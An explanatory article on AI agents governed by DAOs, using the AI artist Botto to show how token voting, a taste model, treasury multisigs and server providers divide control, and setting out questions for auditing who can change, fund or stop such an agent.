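# AI agents governed by DAOs: who controls them, who is liable and who can stop them

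## What a DAO-governed AI agent is

A DAO-governed AI agent is an AI system that acts largely on its own while people who hold a crypto token vote on how it develops and what happens to the money it earns. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as publishing, trading or paying, without a person approving each one. A *DAO*, short for decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that shares a treasury and votes on decisions, usually giving more votes to members who hold more tokens. When a DAO governs an AI agent, no company or person is clearly in charge. The best-documented example is Botto, an AI artist that has made and sold images since October 2021.

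Mario Klingemann, the German artist who conceived Botto, told Fortune (2025) that it was an "inverse cyborg", a machine that humans augment rather than a human with machine parts. The paper *Botto* (Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein, 2022) describes an attempt to build an agent that makes art of cultural and financial value "without direct human intervention". Its appendix on ethics cautions that talk of a machine's agency can hide how much of the work people do. That caution applies to nearly every DAO-governed agent.

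### The parts

A *blockchain* is a shared record copied across many computers. *Towards An Ownership Layer for the Internet* (McConaghy and Holtzman, 2015) describes it as a database that anyone can add to, nobody can delete from, and nobody owns. Bitcoin runs on one blockchain, and Botto uses another, Ethereum.

People act on a blockchain through a *wallet*, which holds a secret number called a private key. Whoever has the key can sign transactions, and the network carries out a correctly signed transaction without checking who signed it. The key holder therefore controls the wallet, even if it was promised to someone else. Groups often prefer a *multisig*, a wallet that moves funds only when a set number of key holders sign, for example three of six. The public sees wallets as strings of characters without names.

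A *token* is an entry on the blockchain showing that a wallet holds a certain number of units. Most tokens are interchangeable, and people trade them much as they trade shares. A non-fungible token, or NFT, is one of a kind and usually stands for a single item; Botto sells its images as NFTs. A *governance token*, such as Botto's $BOTTO, is a tradable token that gives its holder votes in a DAO.

The last part is the *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that runs as written. For example, it might release a payment once enough votes have come in. A smart contract is immutable if nobody can change it, but developers often keep a key that lets them replace the program.

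A DAO resembles a listed company, a comparison that Weiss (2026) also draws in *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*. Members vote on proposals as shareholders do, and their weight depends on their holdings. Ideally, votes are recorded on the blockchain, and code counts them and carries out the result. Many DAOs instead use a *Snapshot vote*, which takes place off the blockchain and relies on people to carry out the result, so a decision may go unexecuted.

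Suppose a DAO has issued 1,000 tokens, each carrying one vote. Ana holds 550, Ben holds 250, and 200 other members hold one each. Somebody proposes to spend half the treasury on computing power for the DAO's AI. Ana votes in favour, and everyone else votes against. The proposal passes by 550 to 450, although 201 of the 202 members opposed it. Most DAOs also set a *quorum*, the minimum number of tokens that must be voted for a result to count. If the quorum is 500, Ana can meet it alone, but the others cannot meet it without her. She can also sell her tokens, which could give the buyer her majority within a day.

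Botto's website calls its arrangement democratic, but the same page explains that voting power is proportional to a member's stake in $BOTTO. In *In search of aesthetic consensus*, an essay for a 2026 book that BottoDAO co-published, Estorick writes that crypto art has democratic hopes, but that votes people can buy and sell tend towards rule by the rich.

### Four arrangements that people confuse

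Writers use phrases such as "AI DAO" for quite different things. In the case of Botto, an AI artist, a DAO steers the AI. Token holders choose among its images each week, and their choices train the software that makes and sorts the images. They also vote on budgets and on changes to the system. The AI has no vote. Botto's website also describes a core team that leads the DAO and makes decisions about managing the artist.

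Some AI agents have **a token that carries no say over the agent**. The token trades under the agent's name, and its price may climb when the agent attracts attention, but buyers get no vote on the agent's model, instructions or money. From outside, such an agent can look just like Botto, which also has a token and an enthusiastic online following. Telling them apart requires finding the rule that connects a vote to a decision about the agent, and who must carry out that decision. If there is no such rule, token holders have a financial interest but no say over the agent.

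An **AI that holds its own keys** can sign transactions, so it can spend money without a person's signature. This doesn't determine who sets the agent's direction, which could be a DAO, a company or one programmer with access to the server. Witt, Fortes and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "sovereign AI agents" for light programs that individuals run, on their own machines or in the cloud, to do things such as exploit price differences between exchanges. Despite the name, these agents work for whoever runs them.

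An AI can also help govern a DAO by **voting inside it**. *The future of DAOs is powered by AI*, a page by the DAO software maker Aragon, proposes that holders delegate their tokens to an agent that votes for them. An agent might, for example, vote against every proposal to issue more tokens, because new tokens would dilute existing holders. Witt and colleagues consider going further and letting an AI rule on disputes or decide whether a contractor's work is acceptable. They see a problem with both closed and open models. Members cannot inspect a closed model, and using one in effect hands the decision to a central party. With an open model, an attacker can practise on a private copy until an attack works and then use it on the real one.

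Voting agents have struggled so far. In *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, Shreves recounts that NEAR Protocol, a blockchain project, planned to move from AI assistants to AI delegates and finally to an AI chief executive. Shreves also describes a proposal by Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin for personal agents that would learn their owner's preferences and vote accordingly. x23.ai, a service that used AI to summarise proposals and track delegates across 29 DAOs, closed in September 2025 in search of a better business.

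One system can fit several of these descriptions. An agent may hold its own keys and also have a token that carries no voting rights, and a DAO that steers an AI can also let AI delegates vote. A project's own label is poor evidence of which arrangement it has.

### From the self-running artwork to Botto

The term DAO is confusing partly because its meaning has changed. In 2014, Buterin defined a DAO as an entity on the internet that runs by itself and hires people for the jobs it cannot do. The investment firm Variant quotes his formula, "automation at the center, humans at the edges", and says that many DAOs of 2020 to 2022 did not fit it. According to the scholarly article *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, the term now refers to organisations that people set up as smart contracts on an existing blockchain, and the first to attract wide attention was TheDAO, a short-lived venture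 fund of 2016.

Artists took up the older meaning early. *Plantoid* (2015), by Okhaos, collects money and recruits human artists to make its sculptures. In a text also titled *Plantoid*, Myers describes the system as artwork, artist and art dealer in a single piece of software.

Xing and Marwala (2018) describe a general scheme called ArtDAO in *Creativity and Artificial Intelligence*. A program generates images by genetic programming or deep learning, registers their authorship on a blockchain, sells editions on a marketplace, and passes on the income in cryptocurrency. It repeats this until a stopping condition is met. Xing and Marwala wrongly credit the scheme to McConaghy and Holtzman's 2015 white paper. That paper, written for the company ascribe, proposes a registry of who owns which digital work and a search tool to find copies online, but it doesn't describe a self-running art program.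 McConaghy did write about AI-run DAOs in an essay that Aragon cites, so the idea may still be partly his.

The recipe does not involve voters. Xing and Marwala's example of a stopping condition is whether "you" are satisfied with your income, so the person who starts the loop can also end it. The idea of involving a crowd came from a separate project, Abraham, an "autonomous artificial artist" that the artist and programmer Gene Kogan had been developing since the 2010s. Writing in *Guest Blog* in May 2021, Kogan (2021) described an ArtDAO as a vehicle for a "hive mind", whose creativity comes from its members as a choir's voice comes from its singers.

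Klingemann's thinking had developed in a similar way. According to Botto's website, he first had the idea of an autonomous artist in 2006, while experimenting with algorithms that could judge their own output, and in 2018 he wrote a white paper on an artist that a crowd would manage through markets and feedback. He never published it, so outsiders cannot compare the plan with what followed. *This artist has generated $3 million in less than 2 years* (Weiss, 2023) gives a compatible account, in which Klingemann first imagined several AI artists competing for human approval and then settled on one.

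He built Botto with the software collective ElevenYellow, the crypto studio Carbono and the private art collection Colección SOLO. It launched in October 2021, near the peak of the NFT market, and its first two works sold for about $325,000 and $430,000. According to Weiss, the DAO was there to give people a reason to vote on the pictures. Voters received a share of the proceeds, and their votes gave the machine feedback. It is far from obvious that a structure built for this purpose can also hold the machine to account.

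### Token voting in 2026

DAOs have since lost much of their appeal, even among people who funded them. In June 2026 Ali Yahya, a partner in the crypto arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote on X that a decade of experience had shown that "direct democracy is a bad idea". According to Coinlive, which was summarising another outlet's report of the post, he argued that ordinary users do not want to spend their mornings on risk settings and software upgrades. Jake Brukhman, who heads the investment firm CoinFund, replied that governance had happened almost everywhere except on the blockchain.

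Yahya's complaint is that voters have little appetite for the work, which he thinks can be remedied. He blames bad timing for part of the failure and suggests elected representatives, two-chamber systems and AI agents that take on the tedious decisions. Brukhman's complaint is that decisions were made outside the votes. This is more serious for anyone assessing an AI agent, because higher turnout would not fix it.

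Simon Hudson, who helps to run Botto, was more hopeful. He told Weiss that DAOs are "certainly not" dead, though many people have had bad experiences with them. All three men have a professional stake in the answer. Weiss, who has no such stake, remained sceptical.

The figures mostly support the sceptics' view. DL News' *DAOs grew quieter and more concentrated in 2025* covers six large DAOs. The number of proposals fell by 60% to 90% in a year in each of them, and median participation fell in five. Yet the number of votes cast rose in all six, apparently because holders were lending their tokens to delegates, who vote on others' behalf. ForkLog puts average turnout at around 20% and lists organisations that have abandoned or suspended the DAO structure, including Scroll, which halted its DAO in January 2026. Tally, a voting platform that had served hundreds of DAOs, closed in March 2026.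 Its chief executive blamed weak demand, according to The Defiant's *DAO governance platform Tally shuts down after six years*.

In *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper, Born, Gati and colleagues used data from 2022 and 2023 and found that the hundred largest holders had over 80% of the governance tokens in each of four financial projects. Some of those holders were exchanges that may keep tokens for thousands of customers, so ownership is probably less concentrated than the figure suggests. But the researchers also could not identify about a third of the top voters. All these numbers come from DAOs that manage financial software, and people may stay more engaged when choosing pictures than when setting interest rates.

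DAO governance can go badly wrong, as it did in October 2026 at Abracadabra, a crypto finance project once worth $6 billion. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that only two voters took part in a Snapshot vote to wind the project down. They were the proposal's author, with 100 million tokens bought mostly with money from a wallet labelled as the project's treasury, and that same wallet, with 296 million. The standing quorum was 3 billion tokens, more than existed by the proposal's count, so the author included a new quorum of about 300 million, worth some $26,000, and applied it to the same vote. Snapshot still displays the vote as rejected. Former team members hold the keys to the settings, and the current team cannot reach them.

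If Abracadabra's DAO had governed an AI agent, the agent's users and anyone it harmed would have had to work out whether the token holders, the team or whoever held the keys controlled it, who was liable for what it did, and who could stop it.

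## How Botto makes, chooses and sells a work

Botto's software writes prompts, generates tens of thousands of images and discards almost all of them. Nearly every week, token holders vote on a shortlist, and the winning image goes to auction. A voting round runs from Tuesday to Tuesday, and thirteen weeks make up a *period*, which has its own theme.

The DAO changes these rules by voting on Botto Improvement Proposals (BIPs). Some pages of Botto's documentation still describe votes that the DAO has abolished.

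### From random words to a shortlist

An image starts with a prompt, a short text describing what an image model should draw. According to Botto's page on its art engine, an algorithm builds prompts from random words and phrases, reuses features of prompts whose images did well in earlier votes, and adds the period's theme to the end. Token holders used to choose the theme from ten that a language model suggested. Since the DAO passed BIP-89 in 2025, the software has chosen it. Under Botto's text of the proposal, people can overrule the software's choice if dissent is overwhelming or if the core team thinks the theme could damage the brand.

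Botto sends the prompts to text-to-image models built by other organisations, such as Stable Diffusion and Flux.1. Botto's developers don't train these models further, because they want to keep a wide range of styles. Klingemann, the only person who works on Botto's AI code, can add open-source models between periods without a vote. A new model starts with 15% of the images that voters see. Its share then rises or falls with its popularity, and the system drops it if the share stays below 5%. Voters therefore also decide which models Botto keeps using, even if they think they are only choosing between pictures.

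Together the models can produce 70,000 images a week. The *taste model*, trained on past votes to predict what voters will like, picks 350 of them. It chooses images with a range of predicted popularity, and some that differ from anything voters have seen, so that Botto's style does not narrow too quickly.

The shortlist has stayed the same size while output has grown. Yu and Wohl (2026) report in *Who Chooses the Artwork?* that about one image in eleven reached the voters in 2022, when Botto made about 4,000 images a week, compared with one in 200 now when output is at its highest. By January 2025, Botto had generated more than 4 million images that no voter had seen.

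### How an image wins

The 350 new images join those kept from earlier weeks in a pool of 1,050. Botto's app shows a voter two images at a time, and the voter picks one or skips the pair. The app favours images with high scores. An image's score is the number of different people who have voted for it, divided by the number of times it has appeared and multiplied by 100. An image that has appeared 40 times and received votes from ten people scores 25. New images start with a score of 100 and keep it for roughly their first ten appearances, so that each has a chance to be seen. The app shows low-scoring images 20% of the time.

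The score affects what people see, but Voting Points (VP) determine which image wins. According to Botto's *Voting Points (VP)*, each $BOTTO token that someone stakes (locks in a smart contract) yields one VP a week, and anyone who logs in gets 100 VP free. Unused points expire at the end of the round. A wallet with 200,000 staked tokens therefore has as many VP as 2,000 people who own no tokens.

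When the round closes, the image with the most VP wins. The 349 images with the fewest VP leave the pool to make room for the next 350. The removed images become "Discards" and can no longer become official works, according to Kate Vass Galerie's *Anteism presents Genesis*. In spring 2025 the DAO voted on 520 Discards from Botto's first year and singled out 25, but did not restore them to the official body of work.

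One large holder can decide the result, sometimes in the last minutes of a round. *BIP-95* (MannyBotto, 2026) would have capped each wallet at 100,000 VP per image. It failed in May 2026, by 2.12 million tokens to 1.29 million. Voting power on proposals also depends on staked tokens, so the holders the cap would have restricted had the most say over whether to adopt it.

Two weeks later the DAO unanimously approved a voluntary remedy. Under *BIP-100* (MannyBotto, 2026), anyone with at least 10,000 staked tokens can put VP into a pool for other people to vote with, and keep a cut of the resulting rewards. The proposal describes buying power as a weakness of the system. According to the proposal, many large holders have refrained from using their full weight, but others still swamp smaller voters by "vote dumping". Pools could spread the voting more widely, but only if large holders choose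 to create them, and the creators decide who may join.

Some VP come from access passes, NFTs that Botto and partner communities have issued. In June 2026, MannyBotto acknowledged in *BIP-103* that nine collections of these passes had been issued without the DAO's approval. MannyBotto asked voters to approve them retroactively, and to remove nearly all the VP from a separate set of 471 passes, which together yielded more than half a million VP a week.

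MannyBotto's *BIP-98* (2026) proposed cutting Botto's pool to 512 images because most voters look at only a small fraction of the current pool, leaving many images with little or no attention. Its Snapshot page showed 71.9% in favour about five hours before voting closed on 31 May 2026.

### What the software learns from votes

Votes affect both the prompts and the taste model. For example, Botto's introduction to the process says that if a picture of flowers does well, the software puts more floral words into later prompts, and the taste model lets more floral images through. All votes feed into the training, including those for images that lose. Neither winning nor selling for a high price directly affects the training.

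A large holder can therefore make an image win without teaching the software to make many more like it. How far this protection goes is unclear, because Botto's pages describe it differently. The art-engine page gives an example in which 500 votes from separate voters carry more weight in training than 2,000 from one voter. But according to Botto's *FAQ*, all votes are equal in training, however many VP people spend.

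These statements are compatible. If each person's choice counts once, 500 people count 500 times as much as one person, however many VP that person spends. But the example would also fit a weaker rule, under which each extra VP adds less than the one before. If the system took the square root of each voter's VP, for instance, 500 people with one VP each would count for 500, and one person with 2,000 VP would count for about 45. Someone with 200,000 VP would count for about 447, nearly as much as the 500 people together, whereas the FAQ's rule would still count that person once.

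It is safer to assume that Botto's training discounts large holdings of VP than that it ignores them. BIP-100 suggests this, because it argues that people who vote with borrowed VP will get a larger say in training, which would make little sense if VP had no effect on it. The FAQ is also out of date on other matters, such as how the DAO divides its revenue.

Under either rule, somebody could gain influence by posing as many people. Anyone with a social-media login can open an account with 100 free VP, and BIP-95 acknowledged that a holder could evade its cap by using several wallets. Botto removes a person's votes if they unstake during a round, which makes it harder to reuse the same tokens but does not affect accounts that hold no tokens.

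The feedback is also limited because the taste model gets votes only on images it selected. If it wrongly rejects a whole style, voters cannot correct the mistake unless the deliberately unusual picks include images in that style.

Klingemann said in Fortune's *An 'inverse cyborg' named Botto is using AI and blockchain technology* (2025) that voters face a dilemma between following their own taste and voting for what they think will sell. Voters earn a share of the auction revenue in proportion to the VP they spend, whichever image they back, so they all gain if the winner fetches a high price. Even a voter who dislikes an image therefore has a reason to support it if they expect it to sell well.

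### What the software decides without a vote

Once voters have chosen a winner, software gives it a title. It tries random combinations of words until CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, finds a good match that Botto has not used before. Language models write the description. Voters used to choose the description from five to ten candidates, because early models sometimes produced foul language. BIP-76 ended that vote in 2025. According to Botto's summary of the proposal, the models had become more reliable.

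In the thirteenth week of each period, voting pauses and the taste model chooses the work. It searches the millions of images Botto has generated since it began for the one most closely related overall to the period's twelve winners. Yu and Wohl trace this practice to a period called Interstice. Botto (2024) announced the second work chosen this way, *Horizons of Chronos*, and planned to keep it in the DAO's treasury. Voters still influence the choice indirectly, because they picked the twelve winners and their votes trained the taste model.

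The DAO may extend this to every week. In May 2026 it approved a one-period trial, *BIP-96* (MannyBotto, 2026). Each week the software picks its favourite from the 20 highest-ranked images and publishes its reasons, but the voters' choice still becomes the official work. After the trial, the core team reviews the results, and a permanent change would need another vote. Nobody voted against the trial, even though it could lead voters to give up their main power over the art.

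A new way of making images has also given the software more to do before voting begins. Botto's *Creative Reasoning* describes this process, which started in July 2025 after a DAO vote in June. The original method makes images in bulk and leaves the sorting for later. The new one works on a few images at a time:

1. The software forms a hypothesis, an idea for the session to explore. It may draw on research into the period's theme, three random art trends or a handful of random words. It may also ask a question about itself, such as what its uncertainty looks like.
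2. It generates an image and grades it on qualities such as composition, lighting, "populist appeal" and "meme potential".
3. It compares the image with similar past works and the votes they received.
4. An AI agent uses the results to revise the prompt. The process repeats until an image is good enough or the session reaches its limit, typically ten images.

The software keeps a log of each session and can consult it later. It also uses voters' choices and comments to review whole sessions and improve its methods.

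This process makes only a few hundred images a week, but it started with a sixth of the voting pool. If it makes 300 images and fills a sixth of the weekly shortlist, about one in five of its images reaches voters, compared with about one in 240 for the bulk method. Much of the selection therefore happens inside the session, where the software estimates an image's popular appeal before voters see it.

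### Who is the author?

Yu and Wohl call authorship in Botto "distributed but asymmetrical". People shape the art by voting on images and rules, but the taste model determines which images they can consider. Yu and Wohl are less concerned with who generated an image than with how one image out of tens of thousands comes to count as the work. They argue that an explanation of an AI artist should therefore cover its selection procedures as well as its image models.

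Yu and Wohl are right that voters cannot choose an image they never see, but it is less clear that this makes the software the dominant author. The taste model learns from past votes, Klingemann adjusts how it learns, and the DAO can change the rules. Some of the asymmetry that Yu and Wohl find between people and software is therefore between ordinary voters and the people who build the system.

Yu and Wohl acknowledge that they relied on Botto's own documentation, which led them into at least one error. They write that the DAO chooses each work's description, but this stopped being true with BIP-76. They suggest that future researchers study voting patterns or interview members. Studying voting patterns would probably require Botto's cooperation, because although votes on proposals are public, weekly votes on images take place inside Botto's app, where outsiders cannot check them. Botto's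 documents also do not fully disclose how the taste model scores images.

In their 2022 paper, Klingemann and colleagues formally describe the system and report that more than 3,000 people helped evaluate images and manage the artist. Klingemann and Hudson are both authors, so the paper is not an independent check either.

### Sales and who gets the money

The system records the winning image on the blockchain as an NFT, a step called minting. Bidding on SuperRare, an online marketplace for digital art, opens on Wednesday and closes on Friday.

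Botto earned $3 million in its first year and a half, according to Fortune (2023). In its review of 2025, Botto reported sales of about 645 ETH, the currency of Ethereum, worth $1.84 million before marketplace fees. Together these figures come to about $4.8 million, but the total must be higher because they exclude sales from late April 2023 to the end of 2024 and after 2025. Weiss wrote only of "millions" in June 2026.

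Besides 49 works from the weekly auctions, the 2025 revenue includes a separate release of art made with computer code, 22 ETH in resale royalties, and 100 ETH from *Err Hold*, a work from Botto's first year. *Err Hold* accounts for more than 15% of the total. Demand for the weekly works has been a concern. Botto has considered a minimum price that would rise by 0.1 ETH after each sale and fall by the same amount after each failure to sell. Unsold works would stay in the treasury. In 2026 the DAO also discussed minting half as often, according to the meeting list on Botto's *Collective Intelligence*.

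Botto's pages give three different rules for dividing the proceeds. The oldest, described in Botto's *Rewards*, splits them evenly between voters and the treasury. A later rule set aside 20% for liquidity, a reserve of $BOTTO and ETH that makes the token easier to trade. MannyBotto's *BIP-78 v2* extended that rule in 2025, and the FAQ still presents it as current, but the DAO replaced it on 17 October 2025, when it passed the several parts of BIP-83.

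| Rule | Voters | Treasury | Liquidity | Reputation rewards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Oldest rule | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| BIP-78 v2 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| BIP-83, from October 2025 | 40% | 50% | 0% | 10% |

The new 10% share goes to people who earn reputation points, for instance by writing useful comments. *BIP-83 (F): Reputation-based rewards* (hudsonsims.eth, 2025) presented this as a way for smaller holders to earn a greater say. Botto's full proposal kept the points system secret at first to make it harder to game, so participants had to trust the people running it to score them fairly.

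BIP-83 is the latest of these rules, but its split may no longer apply in full. Under a condition hudsonsims.eth included in *BIP-83 (C): Liquidity Management Restructure*, the 20% liquidity share would return, subject to a cap, if no centralised exchange listed $BOTTO within a year. That year ended on 17 October 2026. The condition does not specify whose share would shrink. In June 2026, BIP-100 still described the voters' 40% as current.

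Suppose a work brings in 10 ETH under the October 2025 split. The treasury gets 5 ETH, voters share the value of 4 ETH, and the remaining 1 ETH funds reputation rewards. Someone who spent 1% of all the VP that week receives the value of 0.04 ETH if they have at least 100 $BOTTO staked. People who vote only with the free 100 VP help train the software but get none of the voters' share.

Voters receive less than 40% of Botto's total income. In 2025 they received 138 ETH, about 21% of reported sales. This is probably because the 40% share applies to the weekly auctions, while the total also includes special releases and other income, and is counted before marketplace fees.

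Since BIP-83, voters have received their rewards in $BOTTO instead of ETH. They can sell the tokens or stake them, and each token they stake adds one VP to their weekly allowance. The proposal describes the change as a way for participants to compound their stake. The people who already cast the most VP therefore receive the most new tokens, which they can stake to get more VP.

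## How to find out who controls a DAO-governed agent

People control an agent if they can change what it does, or stop others from changing it, without anyone else's permission. Botto's *Governance* lists four things the DAO governs: the algorithm, the artist, the auction and the protocol, which covers everything else. That list shows what people vote on. An audit also has to find anyone who could bypass or overrule the votes. It can take these questions in order:

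1. Who can change the agent's code? Ask who has write access and who must approve a change.
2. Who runs the servers, and who could cut them off? Ask whose name is on the hosting account and who pays the bill.
3. Who can move the money? Look up the treasury wallet on the blockchain and ask who holds its keys.
4. Who can put a proposal to a vote, and how many tokens does it take to pass one? Compare the written rules with recent votes.
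5. Who carries out the result? Look for decisions that nobody executed, and for changes that nobody voted on.
6. Who can replace the AI model underneath? Check the licence, and whether the agent runs its own copy of the model or rents access to someone else's.

### Who can change Botto's code

Klingemann is the only person who works on Botto's AI code and has the title of Guardian. According to Botto's page on its art engine, he enforces the rule that no human may directly interfere with the art. He also adjusts how votes feed into the training and adds new capabilities when the DAO approves them. Token holders therefore depend on him to build the capabilities they approve.

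In July 2024 the DAO let the Guardian add new image models and prompting techniques himself. Until then each new model had needed its own vote, and verox.eth argued in *BIP-55* that the DAO risked missing good models because they can appear with little warning. The models he adds must be open-source, have no restrictive commercial licence, and not specialise in one medium or one artist's style. He can add them only at the start of a period, must publish the changes, and may not alter the engine's architecture.

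In practice, Klingemann judges whether a change meets these conditions. The conditions don't limit how many models he can add at once. Botto's non-binding guidelines suggest adding one at a time. Three new models with the standard 15% share each would fill 45% of the voting pool. The DAO could take these powers back with another vote, and voters can shrink a model's share by ignoring its images.

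Klingemann may no longer be the only person with access. Botto's list of contributors includes a developer, Anis, who helps maintain and develop the art engine. BottoDAO's *Townhall #065* reports that in mid-2026 someone called Aksel completed a technical audit of the engine, its memory and its agent software. It also lists eliminating the "bus factor", the project's dependence on a few people whose sudden absence would halt it, as a goal. If more people had access, Botto would be less fragile, but token holders would not have any more control.

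If Botto's team published the agent's code, a dissatisfied group could copy it and run its own version, called a fork. According to Botto's page, publishing the code is under discussion, as are cryptographic proofs that the servers ran the published code. In spring 2026 the team planned to publish the code of the front end, the part that voters see, according to BottoDAO's *Townhall #063*. That would let others build new voting apps, but those apps would still depend on the team's engine.

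### Who runs the servers

In October 2023, BottoDAO set out who would look after Botto's machines in a proposal called BIP-43a. The core team was leaving ElevenYellow, the software collective that helped build Botto, and ElevenYellow would continue as a vendor. It would set up and maintain all the hardware, manage its security, deal with hosting companies such as Amazon Web Services, and pay the bills in ordinary money. The DAO would reimburse it in a token pegged to the dollar.

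Under BIP-43a, the DAO chooses the provider, so token holders can vote to replace ElevenYellow. But a company that manages the servers could switch them off before the vote closed. A replacement provider would also need ElevenYellow or the core team to hand over the code, the trained taste model, the image archive and the passwords. The hosting company could suspend the account too.

INCA, a research group that studies DAOs, argued in a 2025 brief that physical control of Botto's servers overrides the will of the DAO. BIP-43a supports the argument, at least for the period it covers. ElevenYellow could use this power to defy a vote, but neither document reports that it ever has.

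INCA is less convincing on money. The brief refers to significant treasury payments to the main service provider but gives no figures. According to BIP-43a, ElevenYellow had paid costs averaging about $24,000 a month, and it offered to waive about $17,000 of that for at least a year. The remaining $7,000 or so was small compared with the $70,000 a month, plus tokens, that the proposal requested for core contributors. The waiver could still have given ElevenYellow influence, because the DAO would have found it hard to replace a supplier that was subsidising it.

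Before BIP-43a, one member warned on Botto's forum that ElevenYellow's interests might increasingly diverge from the DAO's, and asked the team to put the relationship in writing. The proposal did so in part, describing ElevenYellow's duties as a vendor but not how it would hand over the systems if the DAO dismissed it.

In 2026 BottoDAO planned to move from AWS to RunPods, another hosting service. The software would run in containers, which work the same way on different machines, so that it could later move to decentralised networks. Until that second move, one company could still cut off Botto's hosting, so an auditor should ask who holds the RunPods account.

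### Who can move the money

According to Botto's *Treasury*, the treasury is a multisig with six keys, all held by team members, and any three can approve a payment. Blocking a payment takes four refusals, because three would leave three willing signers. Losing four keys would freeze the funds. Token holders can vote to instruct the signers, but the vote cannot make them sign or prevent any three of them from spending.

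The page does not name the key holders, and it is old, since it still gives Botto's original division of revenue. The blockchain shows the signers' addresses, so an auditor can check the number of keys there and then ask the team who holds each one. The key holders may have changed in 2026, though people who leave a team do not automatically lose their keys. BottoDAO's *Townhall #062* reports that the team had halved its spending and that choobie, who had led the core contributors with Hudson, had stepped back from daily work.

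The treasury's key holders could also change the rules under which token holders vote. Botto's *Snapshot Votes* lists the multisig and the original treasury wallet as administrators of the DAO's Snapshot page, and administrators can change the page's settings. At Abracadabra, the finance project that changed its quorum to close itself down, former team members kept administrator access and the current team could not get it back.

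Token holders have also voluntarily handed some financial decisions to the Treasury Working Group. In October 2025 the treasury held about 610 ETH, then worth some $2.8 million, that was earning nothing. *BIP-83 (D)* (hudsonsims.eth, 2025) proposed that the group invest it and review the portfolio every month. The proposal includes a non-binding example allocation and also lets the group sell minor assets worth less than $30,000. Voters approved the proposal by 4.47 million tokens to 645,000. Another part of BIP-83 lets the group move the reserves that support trading in $BOTTO from one blockchain to another.

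This is a reasonable way to run a treasury, since few token holders want to vote on every transfer. But an auditor then has to find out who ultimately holds the delegated powers. Botto's list of contributors names Tom, a former chief financial officer of the crypto company CoinList, as treasury manager, and Raul, who runs an advisory firm, as adviser. BIP-43a made a treasury manager responsible for reporting to the DAO and signing off the vendor's reports. The DAO therefore relies mainly on information from the team to check the treasury, though anyone can compare that information with transactions on the blockchain.

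### Who can put and pass a proposal

Anyone can draft a Botto proposal, but the core team manages its path to a vote. Under Botto's *Governance Process*, the proposer first discusses the idea on Discord and fills in a template. Governance moderators then have 48 hours to review the draft, or 72 over a weekend. Forum debate then lasts seven days, and the Snapshot vote lasts 72 hours. With a full 48-hour review, these stages take about twelve days, so a vote is a slow way to deal with an emergency.

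Moderators can request changes, extend the debate, and agree on the voting date and summary with the author. The team then locks the forum text and launches the vote. Botto's website has named choobie and Hudson (as "hudsonsims") as moderators, so the people who led the core team also reviewed proposals about that team. The rules give moderators no explicit veto, but they also provide no appeal for an author whose proposal never gets a date.

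Practice does not always follow the written rules. Officially, only one Snapshot vote may run at a time, but two closed on the same day in May 2026, one on BIP-95 (the failed cap on large holders) and one on the size of the image pool.

To pass, a Botto proposal needs a quorum of 500,000 staked tokens and two-thirds of the votes. It can therefore pass with as few as 333,334 tokens in favour. The latest breakdown in Botto's *Token Distribution* is from 30 November 2024, when 93.9 million tokens existed and holders had staked about 31.3 million. Those 333,334 tokens were then 0.36% of the supply and 1.1% of the staked tokens.

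However, 333,334 tokens are enough only if opponents bring the turnout up to 500,000. If nobody votes against, supporters must provide the whole quorum. Opponents can therefore help a proposal pass by voting against it. For example, a proposal with 400,000 tokens in favour and none against fails for lack of a quorum, but if an opponent casts 100,000 tokens against it, it passes with 80%.

Real votes have been much larger, as four examples show. The last column compares turnout with the tokens staked in November 2024, so it is only approximate.

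| Proposal | For | Against | In favour | Turnout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BIP-78, April 2025 | 3.42 million | 9.66 million | 26.2% | 42% |
| BIP-83 (D), October 2025 | 4.47 million | 0.65 million | 87.4% | 16% |
| BIP-95, May 2026 | 1.29 million | 2.12 million | 37.8% | 11% |
| BIP-100, June 2026 | 2.97 million | 0 | 100% | 9% |

BIP-78 shows that holders who usually don't vote can do so when something matters to them. *BIP-78* (MannyBotto, 2025) proposed a new revenue split that included 5% for an "Autonomy Wallet", which a multisig would control at first and an AI agent later. Almost three-quarters of the votes were against it. MannyBotto's second version dropped the wallet and passed, which suggests that the wallet was the problem, although other terms also changed.

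Goverland, a site that displays DAO votes, labels BIP-78 "Succeeded" despite this result. An auditor should read the counts and apply the DAO's own rules. Snapshot also shows how each wallet voted, so an auditor can work out how few wallets could have passed or blocked a proposal.

The idle holders can stop a small group from pushing a proposal through if they notice in time, which is a reason not to treat the regular voters as the people in control. The holders of the 9.66 million tokens that defeated BIP-78 could have outvoted all the participants in any one of the other three votes.

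The treasury's own tokens could matter even more. It held 15.5 million in November 2024, and Botto's rules do not bar them from voting. If three key holders had staked those tokens, they could have blocked any proposal in the table. They could also have passed a proposal with 7.7 million tokens voting against it, which is more than opposed any proposal in the table except BIP-78. There is no sign that they have tried, and the staking would be visible on the blockchain, but the DAO could still prohibit it in advance. The team originally received another 20 million tokens, and Botto's breakdown does not show how many it still holds.

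### Who carries out the result

Whoever carries out a Snapshot vote often has to interpret it first. For example, BIP-100 lets large holders put Voting Points into pools for others to use. MannyBotto's summary on the voting page requires a pool's creator to have 10,000 staked tokens, but MannyBotto's forum text lets anyone with Voting Points create a pool, "regardless of stake size". According to the summary, the forum text takes precedence. The forum text may be an older draft, but unless someone has corrected it, the developers must choose which rule to build. The summary also allows the specification to change during development.

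People can also make changes that nobody voted for. Botto's team, for example, issued nine collections of access passes without the DAO's approval. According to MannyBotto's BIP-103, the DAO had approved only four earlier collections. Each pass in the nine collections yielded 700 Voting Points a week. The team also gave guest curators 13 other unapproved passes, at 1,575 points each, instead of paying them in $BOTTO. The team could create voting power over the art because it ran the system that counted the points.

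BIP-103 deserves some credit for disclosing this and putting it to a vote. But its main protection is a promise to ask voters first next time. Software that rejected any new source of Voting Points without an approved proposal would be a stronger protection, although someone would still control that software.

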